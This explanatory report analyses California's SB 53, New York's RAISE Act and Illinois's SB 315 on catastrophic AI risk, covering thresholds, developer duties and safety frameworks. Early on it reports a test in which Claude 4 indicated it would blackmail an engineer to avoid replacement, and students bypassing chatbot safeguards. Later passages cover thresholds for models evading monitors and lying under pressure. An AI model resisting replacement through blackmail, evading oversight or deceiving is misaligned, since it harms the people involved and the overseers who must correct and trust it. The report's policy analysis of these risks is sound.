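# State Disclosure Laws on Catastrophic AI Risk in the Absence of a Federal Law

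## Why states began to regulate catastrophic AI risk

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. Congress has passed no comparable law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

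States can pass laws to protect their residents' safety without permission from Congress. But a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating an entire subject. Both are forms of preemption. Attempts in Congress to block state AI laws have so far failed.

### Frontier models and the fear of mass harm

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data and designed for general use, so that the same model can write code, answer medical questions or plan a trip. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. The three statutes identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while the model learns, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The threshold applies to the running total, so the speed of the computers doesn't affect whether a model qualifies. A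 computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second reaches the threshold in a million seconds, or about twelve days, while a cluster ten times slower takes nearly four months.

The amount of computing used to train a model serves as a proxy for its capability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that progress in AI has come mostly from spending more resources on training, so the most advanced models at any moment are generally the ones that took the most computing.

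The same analysis set out for legislators why such models might cause mass harm. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students without specialised training used chatbots to look for ways of making a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour they had bypassed the safeguards and had four candidates, with protocols for synthesising them. In a test by Anthropic, a leading developer, the company's Claude 4 model received information that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and it indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. In a third case, from 2022, researchers changed an AI system for drug discovery so that it rewarded toxicity, and in six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. This case fits less well because the system was a specialised tool rather than a general-purpose model, and a compute threshold may miss such tools.

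All of these were experiments, and nobody died in them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks by how much is known about them. Scams, biased outputs and privacy violations already have clear victims. For AI-enabled biological attacks, large-scale hacking and loss of human control over a model, the report found that the evidence was growing but incomplete. Some experts expected societal-scale harm within months, while others did not expect it for decades. The state laws deal with this second group of risks, for which legislators who wait for proof may not get it until the harm occurs.

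### SB 1047: a duty of care and a veto

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first bill at the state or national level to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. Its supporters argued that California should put guardrails on AI if Congress was not going to.

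The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to some costly adaptations of them. Before training, developers would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, they would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction, or as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes that a model commits with little supervision. Developers could not have released a model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

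"Reasonable care" is the standard of negligence law. A court applying it here would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models. For a violation that led to death, injury or property damage, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that compute cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million.

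The California Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). By late August, the margins had shrunk to 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The industry had meanwhile split over the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters.

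Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed stringent standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

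Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, and the 2022 drug-discovery experiment supports his point, but a rule that misses some dangerous models can still be right about the ones it covers. Despite this objection, he signed SB 53 a year later, which uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test that reserves the heavier duties for the richest developers. The two bills differed mainly in what they required companies to do. Newsom never objected to a state acting on its own. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially while Congress did nothing.

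### The expert report and "trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to report on how California should proceed. On 17 June 2025, their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which takes no position on any bill.

It argues for disclosure because outsiders have only partial knowledge of the gravest risks, and developers, who know the most about their own models, do not reliably share what they know. In a 2024 index of openness, 14 major developers scored an average of 47 percent for information about risks and 31 percent for information about what they do to reduce them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend policies that generate evidence, such as public reporting by developers, access for outside researchers,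 and a system for reporting incidents. Later rules could then be based on firmer evidence than forecasts.

Bommasani and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify." A government relies on developers for expertise it lacks, and makes sure that someone independent can check their claims. The report uses the history of tobacco to explain why the checking matters as much as the expertise. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while the companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Weaker federal regulation also preempted tougher efforts in the states. The researchers conclude that transparency alone is insufficient, because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is public.

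Gathering evidence before acting is a sound plan only if the evidence arrives before the harm, and no disclosure rule can guarantee that. The report quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts, on the risks of acting early and of waiting, and responds partly by broadening what counts as evidence. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm, and simulations and adversarial tests can likewise justify action before there are victims.

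The report supports a disclosure-only law less strongly than its reputation suggests. Its examples of successful regulation include building codes and compulsory seat belts, which set requirements for what companies build, and pesticide control, in which regulators evaluate a product's toxicity. The legislators themselves decided to begin with disclosure and mostly stop there.

### Three laws in ten months

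Wiener's second attempt was SB 53. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows a 37–0 vote in the Senate on 28 May 2025, but Wiener proposed the bill's transparency requirements only in July, after the expert report. The votes on the bill with those requirements came in September. The Assembly voted 59–7 for it on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

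Amendments to SB 53 meant to address opponents' concerns removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes described the law cautiously, saying it "moves us towards" the principles of their report. Without the audits, the law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims.

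New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was final. That version went further than California's. According to *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Willkie, it barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban similar to the central provision of SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 (BillTrack50, *NY S06953*, 2025). Amendments in March 2026 removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

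Illinois became the third state to pass such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), he did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state regulation of AI developers. The Illinois law largely follows the other two, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement California had cut.

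### Disclosure, conduct standards and licensing

A government that wants to reduce a risk from an industry can choose among rules that differ considerably in strength. A disclosure rule requires a company to say what it does, and the company breaks the rule by saying nothing or saying something false. A standard of conduct requires the company to act in a certain way or take a certain amount of care, and a company that falls short breaks the rule even if it was open about what it did. Licensing makes an activity unlawful until an authority approves it, as when a pesticide maker must register a product before selling it.

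Suppose a developer fully and truthfully discloses a serious risk that its new model will help amateurs build biological weapons, and announces that it will release the model anyway with weak safeguards. The company would comply with a pure disclosure rule. It would violate a conduct standard because it has not taken reasonable care. Under a licensing system, the regulator would have refused the application, and the release would have been illegal from the first day.

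SB 1047 mainly set a standard for developers' conduct, though it also required extensive disclosure, including published protocols, annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours. It banned the release of unreasonably risky models but, unlike a licensing system, did not require official approval. Developers would have judged the risk themselves and sent the attorney general a statement of compliance up to 30 days after a model was in use.

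The three enacted laws are disclosure laws. According to the California committee's analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires disclosure because, according to its findings, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The findings add that collective safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care. SB 1047 would have made such care a legal duty, but SB 53 does not.

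SB 53 also regulates conduct, since it requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published and lets the state fine it for failing to. But the developer decides what the framework says. The developer in the example above could be fined if its framework had promised strong safeguards against biological misuse, but probably not if it had promised little. Illinois's audits are similar, since the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and does not decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

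### What "substitute" means

While there is no federal law, a state law substitutes for one if it does nationwide what a federal law would do. A state law that made only Californians safer would not be a substitute.

A state disclosure law can do part of the job of a federal statute, even though California cannot legislate for Texas. A safety framework that a company posts on its website to comply with California law can also be read in Texas, and it usually describes the same model that is available there. Experts have also suggested, as The Hill reported, that California's rules could become a de facto national standard, given the state's prominence in AI and the lack of federal progress. The state law is a poor substitute for a federal one on incident reporting, because reports of serious incidents go to a California office that may pass them to the federal government but does not have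 to.

Politicians tend to conflate the claim that a state law substitutes for a missing federal law with two others. These are that the state law is a model for Congress to copy, and that it supplements a federal law, which requires one to exist. Newsom (2025) made all three claims within a few paragraphs of *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*. He wrote that the law gives greater confidence to Californians "and by extension, the nation", that it offers a blueprint beyond the state's borders, and that oversight of AI safety involves joint work with the federal government. If Congress copied SB 53 word for word, the law would have succeeded as a model but would no longer be needed as a substitute. It could then begin to matter as a supplement, but only if California required more than Congress did and Congress allowed it.

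Industry opponents of SB 53 also most disliked the prospect of state law taking the place of federal law. GovTech quoted Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as saying that the law's biggest danger was the precedent it set for states "to take the lead in governing the national AI market". His objection would apply much less to a law that only served as a model for Congress.

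## Which developers and which risks the laws cover

The three laws cover a narrow class of harm and a small group of companies, and define both in nearly the same words. The definitions below come from the full text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Those in the New York and Illinois laws match except where noted.

### The definition of catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to mass casualties or enormous property damage. That work includes developing, storing, using and deploying the model. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

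- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

None of the three statutes defines "foreseeable" or "material", or sets a minimum probability for either. In ordinary legal usage, a foreseeable risk is one that a reasonable developer would anticipate, and a material risk is one large enough to matter to a decision. Suppose a company's tests suggest a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 100,000 people. The company could call the risk immaterial because it is so unlikely. A regulator could reply that the risk amounts to an average of ten deaths a year, which is plainly material. The statutes don't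 resolve this disagreement, and all three leave the first judgment to the developer.

"Materially contribute" is a fairly low standard of causation. For example, a model that solved the hardest step in making a pathogen has materially contributed to the resulting deaths, even if a terrorist released it. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, earlier language in the RAISE Act would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, but the final version dropped both tests.

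The casualty threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. The alternative threshold is more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Property can be intangible, so stolen digital assets probably count, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't. A cyberattack that destroyed $300 million of equipment and reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion would not meet the property threshold.

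The human-oversight condition applies only to cyberattacks and crimes, and it may leave a large gap. A gang could use a model to attack a hospital network, directing it at every step, and kill 60 patients. Read literally, the list would exclude this attack because humans, though criminals, supervised the model. The list would include the same gang's use of the model to make a nerve agent. SB 53's findings mention AI-enabled hacking as a concern without this limit.

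Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers information publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It reflects the idea of marginal risk, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took from the expert report. The idea is to focus on the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. For example, a search engine might lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, while a model might guide them through making a pathogen. A developer cannot qualify for the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, because that chatbot also runs on a foundation model.

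The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military operation that uses a model. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

### Everyday harms and slow harms

Most of the harm that people now attribute to AI falls outside this definition. A hiring system that rejected a million qualified women would not pose a catastrophic risk under it, and neither would large numbers of political deepfakes, though other laws may apply to both.

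Fraud is a closer case because theft by false pretence is on the list. A single scam is far too small to qualify, but if a model working on its own cheated 110,000 people out of $10,000 each, the losses would come to $1.1 billion. Coverage would then depend on whether the campaign was a "single incident", a term that none of the statutes defines. One model carrying out one plan might qualify, but thousands of unconnected fraudsters using the same model would not, even if their victims lost just as much.

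The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up slowly. The committee's analysis lists labour market disruption, market concentration and environmental damage among the systemic risks of AI, and none of them arises from a single event. The committee says it chose these risks because each listed act used to require expert knowledge. That reason fits weapons and hacking well but fits loss of control poorly, since there were no models to lose control of before AI.

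### Two tiers of developer

A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. Under the California and New York laws, the computing power it intends to use counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that starts a training run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day.

A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, companies it controls, and companies controlled by the same owner. A small frontier developer owned by a large retailer therefore counts as large, even if it has no revenue of its own. An investor with a minority stake and no control is not an affiliate.

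| Duty or liability | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report when releasing a model | Yes | |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | |
| No retaliation against whistleblowers (California, Illinois) | Yes | |
| Published frontier AI framework, which the company must follow | | Yes |
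| Summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report | | Yes |
| Summaries for the state of risks from internal use | | Yes |
| Registration and fees (New York, Illinois) | | Yes |
| Annual independent audit (Illinois, from 2028) | | Yes |
| Civil penalties for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules | | Yes |

The last row matters most because the penalty provisions mention only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident still breaks the law in all three states, but without a specified penalty, its reporting duties are close to voluntary.

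### Counting the operations

As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate the computing used in training by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to improve it.

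Take a model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

This is 28 percent below the threshold. If the developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes, the total rises to 1.02 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. All three statutes count the original run and any subsequent "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer.

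Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the rule of thumb includes only that fraction, which can greatly reduce the result. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token needs 9 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 30 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the threshold.

### Hard cases

A large frontier developer's framework and transparency reports have to cover only frontier models. If a rich laboratory qualifies as a large frontier developer because of its other models, and it builds a small model that is very good at designing pathogens, those documents need not cover the small model. An earlier version of SB 53 also covered foundation models below the compute threshold, but later amendments excluded them, according to the committee. California and Illinois still encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models,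 and California's whistleblower rules define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model. A safety employee at the laboratory who warned California's attorney general about the pathogen model could therefore have legal protection, even though the company need not publish anything about it.

A small model may also get its abilities from a larger one through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a more capable "teacher". Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, suggests that California may need to also count the computing used to train the teacher, since developers could otherwise avoid the law by releasing only the student. The current text counts computing used to modify a preceding model, but a student is more naturally read as a separate model.

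A start-up might raise $2 billion from investors and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations while having almost no sales. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because investment doesn't count as revenue. It would have to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not what it knows about the model's catastrophic risks. If its revenue reached $600 million in 2027, the heavier duties on large developers would begin in 2028, when the model may be a year old.

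It is less clear whether the laws cover companies that adapt someone else's model. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download and modify them. Curl writes that SB 53 seems to count the original developer's computing, in which case Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively, might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. But the definition of a frontier developer in California and New York suggests otherwise, because it requires the person who trains the model to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. If Alibaba had used 2 × 10^26 operations and Airbnb added 10^22, the result would be a frontier model, but Airbnb would have supplied only a tiny part of the computing.

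That reading is probably better, and it spares companies that nobody meant to regulate. But Curl points out that it also lets application developers such as Cursor and Harvey release models near the frontier with few duties. He proposes counting all the computing but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business.

Whether the laws cover Alibaba depends partly on their territorial limits. The text of SB 53 sets none. New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency*, 2026) covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses similar words only in its section on registration, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New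 Safety* (2026) treats them as a condition for the whole act.

Even New York's narrower wording probably covers a Chinese company that posts a frontier model's parameters online, because this makes them available to New Yorkers, and anyone who runs the model on a server in Albany is operating it in the state. But Alibaba did not disclose how much computing it used for Qwen, so neither regulators nor the companies that build on the model can easily tell whether it crosses the threshold. It is also disputed whether the Constitution lets a state regulate conduct so far away.

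A model that a developer keeps for its own staff is still a frontier model, because the definition depends on training, not release. A large developer's framework must cover internal use, and the company must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use to the state. But a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Providing access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment, and Illinois also exempts research. The public may therefore learn nothing about a particular internal model, even the company's most dangerous one.

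New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California and Illinois have no such exemptions. California's SB 53, however, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

### The dispute over the thresholds

A computing power threshold is a proxy for risk. Bommasani and colleagues describe useful thresholds as "pragmatic compromises" between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. Computing power is practical to measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas it can learn what a model is able to do only by building and testing it. The threshold also keeps the burden small because, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025),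 only a few companies can carry out training runs of this size, and they do so once or twice a year.

The main objection to a computing threshold is that developers can train more capable models with the same number of operations each year. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which otherwise praises SB 53, says that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, if a model took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train when Newsom signed the law in September 2025, an equally capable one would take about 8 × 10^25 by January 2027, which is below the law's threshold. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) also reports that leading laboratories have trained sophisticated models with less computing than earlier ones needed.

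Developers can also move computing from training to inference, the stage at which a finished model answers questions. A model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in a system that compensates with more computing at inference. This hundredfold reduction illustrates what is possible and is not a measured average. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that training a model to use inference well may take very little data or computing. The state laws count that extra training, but not the computing used for inference when people use the model.

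A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of those 200 will be well behind the best models at that time.

Falling costs do limited harm to a threshold meant to cover the most advanced models, because the richest laboratories tend to spend their savings on larger training runs and so stay above it. But if the threshold is meant to cover every model that could help kill thousands of people, it becomes less effective each year, since a capability that is new at the frontier in 2026 may be cheap by 2029. In SB 53's findings, the legislature chose the first purpose. It aimed to track the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it, and acknowledged that those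 companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The compute threshold is a reasonable way to find out what the newest models can do, but it gives much weaker assurance that all dangerous models are under observation.

The revenue threshold is harder to defend. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added it in July 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. It does reduce the problem of too many models crossing the compute threshold. But revenue has no connection with how dangerous a model is, and a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can surely pay someone to write a safety framework. New York gave up a better test. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original RAISE Act combined the compute threshold with a training cost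 of more than $100 million, which would have covered a start-up with rich investors and no customers. However, a cost test also becomes less effective as computing gets cheaper.

### How the thresholds can change

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) defends thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow, but warns that fixed numbers are especially likely to become outdated. Each of the three laws provides for a review, but none lets the reviewers simply replace the number.

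California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It limited its first review to public comments received before 1 June 2026. The legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt its recommendations. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

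The department may recommend replacing the compute threshold with a test of what models can do. The statute requires it to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training or release, and that outsiders can verify. A capability test would track the danger more closely but would have difficulty meeting any of these criteria. The European Union's AI Act combines a compute threshold with other criteria. It presumes that models above 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, lets the regulator consider other measures such as the number of users, and has a scientific panel that can issue alerts about models below the threshold. The example model, at 7.2 × 10^25 operations, would meet the European threshold before any reinforcement learning.

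New York gives more power to its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that may adopt rules to implement the act. Those rules could probably settle how developers should count computing for distilled or fine-tuned models. The office probably could not change the 10^26 threshold, because the legislature wrote it into the statute. From January 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report with any amendments it recommends. Illinois's emergency management agency has until 1 January 2029 to deliver its first such report. If efficiency keeps doubling every 16 months, a capability that took 10^26 operations when SB 53 became law will take less than 2 × 10^25 by that date.

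## What developers must publish

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws already in force. It requires three kinds of document, one of which goes only to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The details below come from AGORA's copy of the statute.

| | Frontier AI framework | Transparency report | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Large frontier developers | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | Large frontier developers |
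| Who reads it | Anyone | Anyone | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know |
| When it is due | At all times, with a review at least once a year | No later than the model's release | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| What the developer may redact | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | The same | No stated right to redact |

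### The three documents

A frontier AI framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Four concern deciding whether a model is too dangerous: the thresholds for judging its capabilities, the safeguards that follow, the review before the developer releases the model or uses it extensively in-house, and the use of outside assessors. Three others are the security of unreleased model weights (the model's parameters), the response to critical safety incidents, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The last three are technical standards, internal governance, and updates to the framework.

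The statute sets no minimum for any of these. On outside assessors, for example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so OpenAI could keep this commitment without ever consulting one.

A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public learns of the change only after it is made.

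The basic transparency report contains mostly product information, not a safety assessment. It lists the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps they took to follow the framework. They may put all of this in a system card, the longer technical document that leading laboratories already publish with a new model.

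Developers do not need approval for a transparency report and can publish it when they release the model. They must also publish one for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but each developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks therefore has a reason to set a high threshold.

Internal-use summaries cover the period before release, when outsiders know least about a model. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internal models public. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments replaced that with confidential summaries that go to Cal OES and are exempt from California's public records law. Developers must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Read literally,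 this wording requires nothing from a developer that did no assessment in a given quarter, although the developer might then be breaking any commitments its framework makes about internal use.

A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. For example, it could black out the steps of a test on pathogen design and note that it did so for public safety. The developer makes the first decision about which redactions are necessary, but it must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later ask for the original.

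### How a promise becomes a duty

Suppose a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, and requires those safeguards to block 99 percent of dangerous requests in the developer's own tests. SB 53 imposes neither rule, but it requires the developer to publish and comply with both. If the developer releases such a model with filters that block only 95 percent, it has broken the law, even if nobody ever misuses the model. If it also announces that the filters meet its standard, it has probably broken the law again by making a false statement. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty for each violation.

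The rule on false statements applies beyond the three documents, so a blog post or an interview with the chief executive could break it. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they have followed their frameworks. The late amendments added an exemption, which applies only if the developer made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

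That good-faith exemption covers only statements, not the duty to comply with the framework. A company that honestly misreads its own rules and breaks them has still violated the statute.

The developer in the example could easily have avoided trouble by promising "appropriate" filters instead of giving a number. It could also lower the standard to 90 percent on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish the new framework and a justification up to 30 days later. The statute sets no standard for a good justification, so "our competitors have released similar models" might be enough. It also leaves unclear whether the old public version still binds the company during those 30 days, but the company would risk making a false statement if it kept citing the 99 percent standard.

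Some developers write exceptions into their safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how companies change these frameworks, gives two examples from 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. A developer that relied on such a clause would still be following its framework.

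### What developers have published so far

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with California's SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI dated its document 30 December. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Until then, critics held OpenAI to its Preparedness Framework under SB 53.

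Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep two sets of rules. Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI separates its documents less clearly. It calls the Frontier Governance Framework its framework under California law, but adds that this document and the Preparedness Framework "together describe OpenAI's practices". A company has good reasons to separate the two, since a voluntary policy can be more ambitious and experimental when breaking it doesn't bring a lawsuit. The separation also lets the company decide which promises the state can enforce. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers can't quietly abandon their commitments, but that protection is much weaker for promises that appear only in the voluntary policy.

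A legal minimum can also lead a company to weaken a voluntary commitment. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how to improve its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its list of changes that it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require a review once a year.

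### Three thresholds for loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that many developers' frameworks share the same basic methods, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, but differ in their thresholds, how often developers test, and the safety margin between a test result and a threshold. For example, three companies differ in how they decide that a model may be getting too hard to control.

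xAI wrote its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) for SB 53. Under the framework, the company would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure.

OpenAI uses three tiers of capability. A model reaches the second tier when it does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs that monitor its written reasoning. At the third tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control.

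Google DeepMind instead looks at how much a model speeds up AI research. Its threshold in early 2025 was progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September 2025 the company changed this to acceleration from "historical rates" and gave no figure.

xAI's rule was the easiest to enforce, because anyone with access to the model could run the benchmark and count the lies. It was also very lenient, since a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. OpenAI's tiers describe a far more serious danger, but the company decides whether a model has reached one by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It doesn't attach particular safeguards to each tier either. Its rule is that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable" levels, and it doesn't define acceptable. The attorney general could have proved a breach of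 xAI's rule with arithmetic. To prove a breach of OpenAI's, the state would have to show that the company's overall judgment was one it did not really make or could not have made.

OpenAI paraphrases the legal definition loosely, referring to a risk of more than 50 "fatalities" and leaving out serious injuries. OpenAI's biological threshold is better drafted. A model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date stops the standard from slipping when each new model improves only a little on the last.

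xAI has since given up its number. In December the company planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks, but in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June, it dropped the MASK limit in favour of unquantified "risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security. By September, Zhu had found no public explanation of the revision from xAI. Zhu doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law. But the removal of a numerical limit on deployment looks like a material modification, and if it was one, SB 53 required a published justification by 30 July.

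Anthropic explained its changes. According to the list in its compliance framework, it revised its risk tiers in all four categories in March 2026, its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons in June, and the automated research threshold again in July. But when Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on the framework's site, so readers could not check the list against them. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep old versions online.

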